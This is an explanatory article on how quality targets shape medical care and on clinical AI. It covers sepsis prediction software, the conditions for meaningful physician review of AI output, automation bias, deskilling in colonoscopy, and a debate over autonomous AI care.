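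The bodies responsible for the measure extended the four-hour limit to six hours and excluded cases where the diagnosis was uncertain. Misdiagnosis of pneumonia continued. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults*, a 2024 study of 17,290 patients treated for pneumonia in 48 Michigan hospitals, found that 12% were inappropriately diagnosed, with the highest risk among older people and those with dementia. The four-hour rule probably increased the rate of an already common error, but nobody has established by how much nationally.

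### What happened when Britain paid family doctors for targets

Britain began a much larger experiment in April 2004, when the National Health Service introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF). The QOF originally contained more than 150 measures and supplied 20 to 25% of a family practice's income. The NHS later dropped some of the measures, and in 2016 Scotland ended payment for all of them, so researchers could study how care changed both when payments began and when they stopped.

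Early results were encouraging. Campbell and colleagues (2009) followed 42 English practices from 1998 to 2007 and compared their 2005 scores with the trend before the QOF. According to *Gillam Supp Table 1*, a summary of research on the QOF, scores were above that trend by 4.3% for heart disease, 8.2% for diabetes and 12% for asthma.

The gains over trend did not last well. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed 30 studies and reanalysed the data where they could. One year after payment began, the median rewarded measure stood 6.1 percentage points above its earlier trend. After three years it stood only 0.7 points above. Care was still better than in 2003, but it had been improving before the scheme and might have reached much the same level without it. The pattern varied with the kind of measure (all figures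 are median differences from the earlier trend, in percentage points):

| Kind of measure | 1 year after payment began | 3 years after payment began | 3 years after payment ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple steps, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −18.0 |
| Complex steps, such as diabetic eye screening | +24.3 | +10.1 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate outcomes, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −12.7 |
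| Treatments and vaccinations | +3.8 | +3.2 | −2.8 |

Financial incentives worked best on steps that take some organising and that practices had often missed. They did little for blood pressure control, which also depends on the patient and on how well the drugs work.

The last column is harder to interpret. Practices seem unlikely to have abandoned far more care than the scheme had ever added. Some doctors probably went on examining diabetic patients' feet but stopped filling in the form, and Ho and colleagues warn that the data can't easily separate a change in care from a change in recording. Still, practices clearly responded to the payments. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* found that the uptake of weight, cholesterol and alcohol checks among people with serious mental illness changed immediately when the QOF stopped paying for them, and again when it resumed.

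Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, concluded that improvements in rewarded care had small detrimental effects on unrewarded care. In the review by Ho and colleagues, nineteen measures that never carried a payment were exactly on trend after one year and 1.9 points below it after three. The loss was larger for simple steps (4.3 points) and close to nothing for treatments (0.2 points). So k was probably above zero in Britain, but far from the extreme of the two-task example. Still, the median gain on rewarded care after three years was smaller than the median loss on unrewarded care, a disappointing result for payments that made up a fifth of a practice's income.

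Campbell and colleagues also asked patients how often they saw their usual doctor. This continuity was steady until the scheme began in 2004, then fell immediately and stayed at the lower level. The scheme may not be the only cause, because practices were also under pressure to offer quick appointments with any available doctor. But a practice that hires nurses to run a diabetes clinic can raise its score while its patients see less of their usual doctor, who is more likely than a stranger to notice that a 78-year-old has become unsteady.

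### Treating past the benefit

Targets can lead doctors to overtreat patients as well as to misdirect their effort. Most measures, like the blood pressure target in ACCESS, have no lower limit, so even a doctor with unlimited time could harm a patient by lowering a measured value too far.

Kerr and colleagues (2012) looked for overtreatment among nearly a million patients with diabetes in the US veterans' health system, where clinics had worked hard on controlling blood pressure. About 8% showed signs of possible overtreatment, meaning their blood pressure was below 130/65 and they were either taking at least three blood pressure drugs or had recently had their treatment increased. The rate ranged from 3% to 20% between facilities and was higher at those that got more patients below the official limit of 140/90.

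The ACCORD trial (2008) assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease to an HbA1c target of either below 6% or between 7 and 7.9%. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment early, after 257 deaths in that group against 203 in the other. Blood sugar low enough to need medical help was about three times as common in the intensive group. The trial shows that patients can do worse even when their measured blood sugar improves. But it tested a treatment goal stricter than most quality measures, so it doesn't show that any payment scheme caused deaths. Despite these results, the QOF tightened one of its blood sugar targets from 7.5% to 7% in 2009, then reversed the change two years later.

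Older people have the most to lose from tight blood sugar control, since low blood sugar can cause a fall or confusion and the benefits take years to appear. In US survey data on 1,288 people aged 65 or over with diabetes, Lipska and colleagues (2015) found that about 62% had an HbA1c below 7%, and the share was similar in people with good and very poor health. More than half of those below 7% took insulin or a sulfonylurea, the drugs most likely to push blood sugar too low. Newer diabetes drugs seldom cause low blood sugar by themselves, so an HbA1c below 7% is less risky for many patients today. Measures based on HbA1c usually count a result the same way regardless of which drugs produced it.

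Doctors also find it hard to cut back treatment. Sussman and colleagues (2015) found that among older veterans with diabetes, doctors reduced treatment in only 27% of cases when HbA1c was very low and 19% when blood pressure was very low. Targets aren't the only cause, because doctors dislike stopping a medicine that seems to be working. But a measure that rewards only lowering these numbers gives doctors no reason to overcome that reluctance.

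### The patients whom doctors leave undertreated

Without a target, patients often go untreated. In surveys from August 2021 to August 2023, the US National Center for Health Statistics found that 48% of adults had high blood pressure, defined as a reading of 130/80 or above or current treatment for it. Only 59% of those adults knew they had it, 51% took medicine for it, and 21% had it under control. Using the older limit of 140/90, Muntner and colleagues (2020) found that control rose from 32% in 1999–2000 to 54% in 2013–14, then fell to 44% by 2017–18.

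Some of these people never see a doctor, but seeing one doesn't guarantee that their blood pressure will be controlled. Berlowitz and colleagues (1998) followed 800 men with high blood pressure at veterans' clinics for two years. The men averaged more than six blood pressure-related visits a year, yet about 40% still had readings of 160/90 or more, and doctors increased treatment at only 7% of visits. Careful judgement about dizziness and falls is unlikely to explain all of the other 93%. More often, the visit was probably about something else, or the doctor decided to wait for one more reading.

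Measurement can help clinicians control patients' blood pressure. Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a large integrated health system, listed all its patients with high blood pressure and regularly sent clinics reports on how many had it under control. It also simplified drug treatment and let medical assistants do follow-up checks. Jaffe and colleagues (2013) reported that the share of these patients with controlled blood pressure rose from 44% to 80% between 2001 and 2009, while the average for US health plans rose from 55% to 64%. Nobody knows how much of Kaiser's improvement came from measurement, but it could hardly have run the programme without knowing whose blood pressure was high.

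*From Volume to Value*, a review of financial incentives in primary care, found fairly consistent improvements in processes of care, including the management of high blood pressure, but limited, inconsistent effects on patient outcomes. Petersen and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 12 veterans' clinics to different incentives. In clinics where individual doctors could earn a bonus, the share of patients who had controlled blood pressure or received an appropriate response to a high reading rose by about 8 percentage points more than in the comparison clinics. Abnormally low blood pressure did not become more common. The gain faded once the payments stopped.

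This evidence also complicates the case of the 78-year-old woman with a reading of 148. SPRINT, a trial of intensive blood pressure treatment, included 2,636 people aged 75 or over. Those whose doctors aimed for an upper reading below 120 had 102 major cardiovascular events, compared with 148 events among those whose doctors aimed for below 140. The lower-target group also had fewer deaths and no more falls that caused injury. A doctor who left every patient her age at 148 out of caution would therefore cause many strokes. But SPRINT excluded people whose pressure dropped very low on standing, and she gets dizzy when she stands. The trial supports the target for most people her age but doesn't settle whether it is right for her.

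### Sepsis, where a reporting rule met prediction software

Sepsis develops when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can kill within hours, and its early signs resemble those of many other illnesses. For these reasons, a rule measures how US hospitals treat sepsis, and hospitals use software designed to predict it.

Since 2015, CMS has required hospitals to report their sepsis care under a rule called SEP-1. Hospital staff review up to 20 cases a month and check whether doctors completed a list of steps. Within three hours of a patient meeting the rule's definition of sepsis, staff must measure lactate (a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen), take blood cultures and give antibiotics. Patients with low blood pressure or very high lactate also need 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or 2.4 litres for someone who weighs 80 kg. If the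 first lactate result was raised, staff must repeat the test within six hours. As in ACCESS, the whole case fails if staff miss one required step. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, puts average compliance at about 49%.

Early studies found that patients who got the full list were less likely to die, but this may be because they were easier to treat. Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, had clinicians read the records of 590 patients at four teaching hospitals. Of those whose care complied, 11.9% died in hospital, against 16.1% of the rest. The researchers then adjusted for more and more of what made the patients different:

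| What the comparison takes into account | Odds ratio for death with compliant care |
|---|---|
| No patient characteristics | 0.60 |
| Age, other illnesses and similar background | 0.71 |
| Also the source of infection | 0.71 |
| Also the severity of illness | 0.86 |
| Also signs of a complicated case, such as confusion or no fever | 1.08 |

The apparent benefit of complying with SEP-1 disappeared in the last estimate, but that estimate is imprecise. Its odds ratio has a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 1.91, where a value below 1 favours compliance, so a large benefit or a large harm remains possible. The patients whose care failed the measure more often arrived confused, without a fever, or with another acute illness that hid the infection. A doctor who spends the third hour working out whether a patient has sepsis or heart failure may fail SEP-1 and still be practising good medicine.

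A wider comparison is more favourable to regulation. From 2013, New York State required its hospitals to follow sepsis protocols and report the results. Kahn and colleagues (2019) compared about a million sepsis admissions in New York and four other states, and estimated that by the end of the study the rules had lowered New York's hospital death rate from sepsis by 3.2 percentage points relative to the other four. Faster treatment surely matters for many patients, but it is less clear that every item in the protocols does. *Completion of the 1-Hour Sepsis Bundle on 90-Day Mortality in Adult Patients* describes similarly mixed findings for a stricter, one-hour list.

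CMS has been moving SEP-1 from payment for reporting to payment for performance, so hospitals have more and more reason to raise their scores. Better documentation is one way to do it. *Improving CMS SEP-1 Sepsis Bundle Compliance With Additional Documentation Measures* (Nassem, 2025) describes a community hospital that wanted to raise its compliance from 57% to 69%. The hospital added a template and a set of standard orders to the electronic record, then monthly education sheets for junior doctors, and, when neither was enough, a compulsory paper form.

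Prediction software offered another way to start treatment sooner. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals started using it. The model performed poorly when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) independently tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they tested, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. Results elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic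 orders as an input, so it was partly detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

Those figures describe software that Epic replaced in 2022, though more than 100 organisations still used it in August 2025. The second version is a different kind of model, which each hospital can tune to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and was better at every site. When it correctly predicted sepsis, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first acted as if they suspected it.

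Most of the sepsis model's alerts are still false because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the model did best, about 18 in every 1,000 patients in the analysis had sepsis. With the alert level set to catch 60% of them, the model correctly flags 11 and wrongly flags 4% of the other 982, or 39 people, so only about one flagged patient in five has sepsis. For warnings about the next 12 hours, clinicians would have to assess between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case. At five minutes each, that would take roughly two to three hours, and on a busy ward the time has to come from other patients. Answering alerts therefore competes with other care for clinicians' hours, as the tasks do in the two-task model.

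The software and the rule also use different definitions of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic trained its second version on a research definition that requires a marked worsening in a score of organ function. SEP-1 has its own criteria, which include signs of inflammation such as fever and a fast pulse, so a patient can meet one definition and not the other. Both definitions also depend on doctors' behaviour. The research definition treats an infection as suspected only if a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help make its own prediction correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, although the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch.

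An alert's accuracy only partly determines whether patients benefit. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of Epic's first, weaker model in MetroHealth's emergency department. In the group where doctors and pharmacists both saw the alert, patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital. In a before-and-after study by Boussina and colleagues (2024), compliance with the sepsis list rose by 5 percentage points and the death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points after the University of California San Diego introduced a different model. These studies suggest that an imperfect alert can help if it reaches someone with time to act on it, but neither shows that trying to improve the measure saved lives.

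### When software pursues the target

In each of these cases, a person decided how to act on the measure. A sepsis alert prompts a doctor to check the patient, whereas software that manages blood pressure may change the dose on its own. Claims about the effects of this difference rest mostly on inference from how such software works, not on trial results.

The most obvious change is that the software reaches every patient. Suppose 1,000 patients are above their blood pressure target. A higher dose would help 900 of them, and the other 100 have a reason to stay on their current dose that the software can't detect. Busy doctors raise the dose for 40% of the first group and, because they sometimes ask the right question, for only 10% of the second. That makes 360 good increases and 10 bad ones. Software that raises the dose for all 1,000 produces 900 good increases and 100 bad ones. Since 540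 more patients gain and 90 more may suffer, the software does better overall unless the average bad increase does more than six times as much harm as the average good one does good.

Doctors' slowness protected some of those 90 by accident. A woman who has fallen is better off when a tired doctor forgets to raise her dose, but software doesn't get tired. If the software's rules ignore dizziness, it also makes that mistake in every clinic that uses it, whereas doctors tend to make different mistakes from one another.

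But software can also ask every patient about falls and dizziness before every change, which few doctors do. If that identified 80 of the 100 patients with a hidden reason, the software would make 20 bad decisions, ten more than the doctors made, but also 540 more good ones. The results therefore depend heavily on what the software asks and records. If the part of the system that sets the dose uses only blood pressure and a list of medicines, the woman's chat message about her fall won't affect her dose.

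Recording more does not guarantee better care either. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* describes a randomised trial of a language model that advised clinicians in Kenyan primary care. The model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect treatment failure, the main clinical outcome. The software would have looked successful if it had been judged only on completed plans.

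If cheap software lets a doctor adjust doses in almost no time, the measured task displaces little other work, k in the two-task model falls towards zero, and the doctor could have more time for falls and side effects. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that when some tasks are easy to measure and others are not, the employer should put them in separate jobs, with stronger incentives for the tasks that are easy to measure. A clinic might make a similar division by letting the software pursue the target and paying the physician a salary to look after everything else.

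Deciding whether to raise the dose for a woman who has fallen is part of both the software's job and the physician's. Dividing the work between them helps only if the software has the physician's information about her before it acts, or if the physician sees the proposed dose in time and has reason to question it.

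## What a physician's review of AI output adds

A 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argues that putting a clinician in the loop does not by itself protect patients. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, the commentary lists four things a reviewer needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. The review can fail if any one of these is missing.

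A physician who doesn't know the system catches only the errors that look odd. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model in Kenyan clinics that misread "FGC", the local shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude. A local clinician would notice both mistakes immediately. But if the software that sets the 78-year-old woman's dose never reads her chat about the fall, its proposal still looks reasonable, and only a physician who knows what the software reads would think to check.

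Physician review becomes a formality when there is no time for it. Price (2024), in *Health AI, System Performance, and Physicians in the Loop*, points out that US regulation has relied on reviewers having enough time. In 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration excluded some decision-support software from its medical device rules, provided that the software was not for urgent decisions, offered more than one recommendation and gave clinicians enough information to evaluate them. Price objects that a busy professional may simply accept the first recommendation.

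A clinician may spot the error but lack the authority to stop it. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, which used newborn discharge from hospital as its test case, found that noticing a problem, recording it or passing it on did not necessarily give a person control over the final decision. A nurse who knows that the 78-year-old is unsteady can be in the same position if only the prescriber can block the dose.

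The ability to intervene matters most when software acts by itself. Clinicians then need to know what the system has already done, what it will do next and how to stop it, according to *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. If the pharmacy has already sent a patient stronger tablets, a physician's override changes the record but doesn't stop the patient from taking them that evening.

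*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), a viewpoint in The Lancet, goes further and calls human-in-the-loop oversight more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection. Experiments can test that claim by measuring how often reviewers catch errors.

### How good a reviewer has to be

Physicians who correct an AI's mistakes will sometimes also change a correct output into a wrong one. Review makes care more accurate only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes:

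errors removed per output = e × c − (1 − e) × s

Here e is the share of AI outputs that are wrong, c is the share of wrong outputs that the physician corrects, and s is the share of right outputs that the physician makes wrong.

If a physician corrects half of an AI's errors but spoils 2% of its correct outputs, review reduces the total number of errors only when the AI's error rate is above a break-even point of just under 4%. When the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the physician corrects 10 of every 100 outputs and spoils 1.6. When it is wrong 2% of the time, the physician corrects one and spoils about two, so review makes the results slightly worse. Some errors matter more than others, and a physician who stops one fatal overdose can spoil many trivial recommendations and still do more good than harm. But as the software improves, physicians have to be more selective about which outputs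 they change for their review to remain useful.

### What physicians do when the AI is wrong

An experiment in mammography produced some of the most worrying figures. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with a suggestion from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, so that the readers would come to trust the system. Among the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

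| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists always had a suggestion, so the table doesn't show how well they would have done alone, and some of the gap probably reflects help from the right suggestions. The researchers made up the suggestions and made nearly a third of the later ones wrong. Readers who meet errors that often might become suspicious, and they might be even less watchful with a real product that is wrong once in fifty cases.

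Explanations of AI output have helped clinicians less than designers hoped. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave written cases to 457 clinicians and found that systematically biased AI lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports that giving these clinicians images that showed which parts of a scan had influenced the AI did not significantly reduce this loss.

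Language models raise the same problem in a more persuasive form, because they can argue for their answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, tested 44 physicians who had taken a course on using such models and had learned that the models make mistakes. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult a model's advice or ignore it. For one group, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the group whose advice had no planted errors, so neither training nor the freedom to ignore the advice fully protected physicians from the errors.

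Citations can make matters worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions first alone and then with a model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The researchers then looked at the questions on which a physician and the model disagreed:

| | Advice without a supporting citation | Advice with one |
|---|---|---|
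| Physician was wrong and adopted the model's right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and resisted the model's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

When the model's answer included a citation, physicians switched to the right answer 43 more times per 100 cases in which only the model was right, and to the wrong answer 57 more times per 100 cases in which only the physician was right. At these rates, citations help overall if cases where only the model is right are at least 1.3 times as common as cases where only the physician is, which is probably true with a good model. But citations also remove most of the protection that review is supposed to provide. The answers with citations may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole effect.

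A physician who agrees with an AI's wrong diagnosis may have been wrong without the AI too. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 93 of those the pathologist's diagnosis matched its error. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also made a wrong diagnosis without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had changed from a right diagnosis to a wrong one. Some cases are difficult for everybody, and a reviewer can correct few of the AI's errors if both find the same cases difficult.

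*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 voice consultations between thirteen Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors could see its possible diagnoses in only about half of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations with the display and 38.8% without it. The display therefore accounts for at most 17 points of the agreement, and with so few cases even that difference could be due to chance. Doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the display and 62.3% without it. However, one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors without the display had no reference sources,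 which probably overstates the display's benefit.

Experiments may also exaggerate how readily doctors copy an AI in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot prepared some real patients for a specialist's visit. When the researchers later tried to tell from the doctors' notes which patients had used it, they did hardly better than guessing.

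### Why two opinions can be worse than one

Radiologists also find it hard to combine an AI's opinion with their own. Suppose that 10% of patients with a certain cough have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. The AI gives a positive result that is nine times as common in people with pneumonia. If the two findings are independent, the radiologist can multiply them:

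odds = 1/9 × 4 × 9 = 4 to 1, a probability of 80%

But the AI may have responded to the same shadow, in which case the radiologist's own reading adds nothing. The odds are 1/9 × 9, or 1 to 1, and the probability is only 50%. A radiologist who multiplies as if the two findings were independent will be far too confident. The opposite mistake is to give the AI too little weight. If the findings really are independent, but the radiologist treats the AI's result as only twice as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, the probability comes out at 47% instead of 80%.

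*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 180 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. They gave the predictions too little weight and mistakenly treated them as independent of their own reading. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Seeing the patient's clinical history also improved accuracy. The paper concludes that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own reading better, most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist, and few to both.

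Trials with language models show a similar pattern. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Physicians who could use GPT-4, an early language model from OpenAI, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the conventional group, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Physicians with access to the model therefore missed most of the benefit it could have provided.

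Later trials found larger gains for physicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of them. In Goh and colleagues (2025), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on treatment decisions than those without it but took longer. In Everett and colleagues (2026), the AI gave its opinion either before or after the physician did, and physicians did better both ways than with conventional resources. Physicians with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial. Training in LLM use may also matter. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of 60 physicians in Pakistan, those who could use a model scored about 71% and the others about 43%.

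Physicians usually do better with an AI's help than without it, although the size of the gain varies a lot. However, adding a physician to an AI often fails to improve the AI's answers on written cases. In one experiment Price describes, physicians did better than the AI alone when they received full and accurate explanations of its recommendations, but worse than the AI alone when the explanations were sparse, or full but partly inaccurate.

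### A trial with patients in Kenya

Written cases supply the relevant facts and have no patient outcomes to measure. The trial of a language model in Kenyan primary care followed real patients for two weeks. Ranji used it to argue that better processes need not mean better outcomes, but its results are less discouraging than his argument suggests.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and diagnose and prescribe independently, but they are not physicians. The tool read their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which they could ignore. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

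A panel of family physicians judged 2,000 of the records. The odds that the record contained an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high. The software could paste its suggestions into the notes, so some of this improvement may reflect better notes more than better care.

Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. Failure could mean returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering from a missed diagnosis. But the two groups of officers were spread unevenly over clinics. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Five fewer would be a reduction of about a quarter, but Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a reduction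 of half, so it could easily miss a benefit of this size.

The officers' responses to red alerts reveal more about review. The panel examined 1,000 of these alerts and considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. The officers, who had authority to reject the advice, followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought their response was right in only 284 cases. Even if the other 716 included all 82 alerts with neutral or unsafe advice, the officers mishandled sound advice 634 times. They were usually wrong when they departed from the advice, which is the opposite of automation bias.

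The officers also followed some harmful advice. In the study of an earlier version that misread "FGC", physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 and found harmful recommendations in 115. The officers adopted the harmful advice at least in part in 67 of these visits and stopped it in the other 48 (42%). In 118 visits, the advice helped reduce a danger in the officer's original notes. Follow-up found no patient hurt by the harmful advice.

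The trial compares officers who had the tool with officers who did not. Patients received the AI's advice only through an officer, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done better or worse if the clinics had simply followed the AI.

### Colonoscopy, where the measure can hide a loss of skill

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one. It is among the better quality measures in medicine, because finding and removing adenomas prevents cancer. Corley and colleagues (2014) studied about 315,000 colonoscopies and found that patients' risk of a later bowel cancer was 3% lower for each extra percentage point in their doctor's detection rate. US professional societies now set a target of 35%.

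Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves, and the doctor decides whether each is worth removing. This division of labour appears to work. Hassan and colleagues (2023) pooled 21 randomised trials with about 18,000 patients and found a detection rate of 44% with the software and 36% without it. The software did not clearly help doctors find more of the advanced growths, which are the most dangerous, and it led them to remove more harmless ones. Doctors also respond less to the software's prompts as they accumulate, according to Sebin and Karaman Sebin.

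Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked at what happened when the software was off. Four Polish centres introduced it at the end of 2021 and afterwards used it on some days and not on others. The study, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, covered 19 experienced doctors:

| Period | Colonoscopies | Detection rate |
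|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI, all without it | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after its introduction, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after its introduction, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and looked less carefully without it.

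The study was observational, and something else may have changed at the same time. The centres carried out 1,382 of these colonoscopies in the second period, against 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed, and the patients may have been different. Lost skill alone should not cancel the software's whole benefit, yet doctors using AI found adenomas in fewer patients than they had before they started using it. Three months is also a short time to lose an ability that took thousands of procedures to build. The figures fit a lapse of attention as well as they fit lost skill. A longer randomised study comparing doctors who use the software with doctors who never have could show how much of the fall the software caused.

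If doctors do lose skill, the quality measure may not reveal it. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 30% of patients unaided, and the software raises this to 38%. A year later the doctor finds them in only 24% unaided but still in 37% with the software, which runs in nine procedures out of ten. The reported rate is

0.9 × 37% + 0.1 × 24% = 35.7%

That is still above both the original 30% and the 35% target, although one patient in ten gets a worse examination than before the software was introduced. In the Polish centres the combined rate fell to about 24%, so the decline would have been visible in the measure there. A decline in the doctor's own performance is hidden only where the software adds more to the combined rate than the doctor has lost.

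Lost skill would also weaken review. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, meaningful oversight includes the ability to carry on safely when the system is unavailable. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas without the software is also less likely to notice one that the software has missed.

### The case for leaving the physician out

In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published an essay that used these findings to argue against physician review. Its authors were Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and former White House health adviser; Abe Baker-Butler; the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla; and Neal Khosla, who runs a health technology company. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* notes that two of the four have business interests in the field.

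Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argues that AI already matches or beats physicians at five tasks: drawing out relevant information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. It also argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is better than the two together, so a physician who steps in to correct it will probably make its results worse. The paper predicts that autonomous AI will be ready for some real tasks, perhaps many, by 2030. In terms of the formula, its position is that e is already small and still falling, while physicians' loss of skill lowers c.

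In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied that "physicians have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. That may be true, but it doesn't address accuracy. Robert Wachter, who had criticised the four-hour antibiotic rule years before, conceded that AI will often outperform doctors if someone gives it well-chosen facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in its way. But he doubted whether AI can obtain those facts from patients, who often don't know which of their symptoms matter. He cited an Oxford study in which lay people who consulted an AI reached worse diagnoses than the AI did from written cases.

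Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). They said the participants in the Oxford study were passing on somebody else's symptoms and might turn "the worst headache of my life" into a bad headache. They pointed to AMIE, a Google system that interviewed actors playing patients. Expert physicians rated its questioning about the main complaint favourably in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the doctors. They also cited a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real urgent-care visits, in which an AI questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the patients and could look at the AI's recommendations, but reviewers rated the physicians' decisions lower than the AI's recommendations.

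The second study is better evidence because the patients were real and the AI gathered the facts. But Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* objects that it covered mostly simple respiratory and urinary complaints, that the AI was too unsure to recommend anything in 21% of cases, and that the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. Physicians who could see a recommendation also may not have read it. Ranji's objection applies to both studies, which assessed the quality of questions and recommendations but did not establish which patients recovered.

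The JAMA argument is most convincing where the AI has all the relevant information and someone can verify its answers. Most of the trials above used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and current models are much stronger, so the AI's advantage on written cases has probably grown. The argument is weaker where the physician knows something the AI doesn't, such as a patient's recent fall.

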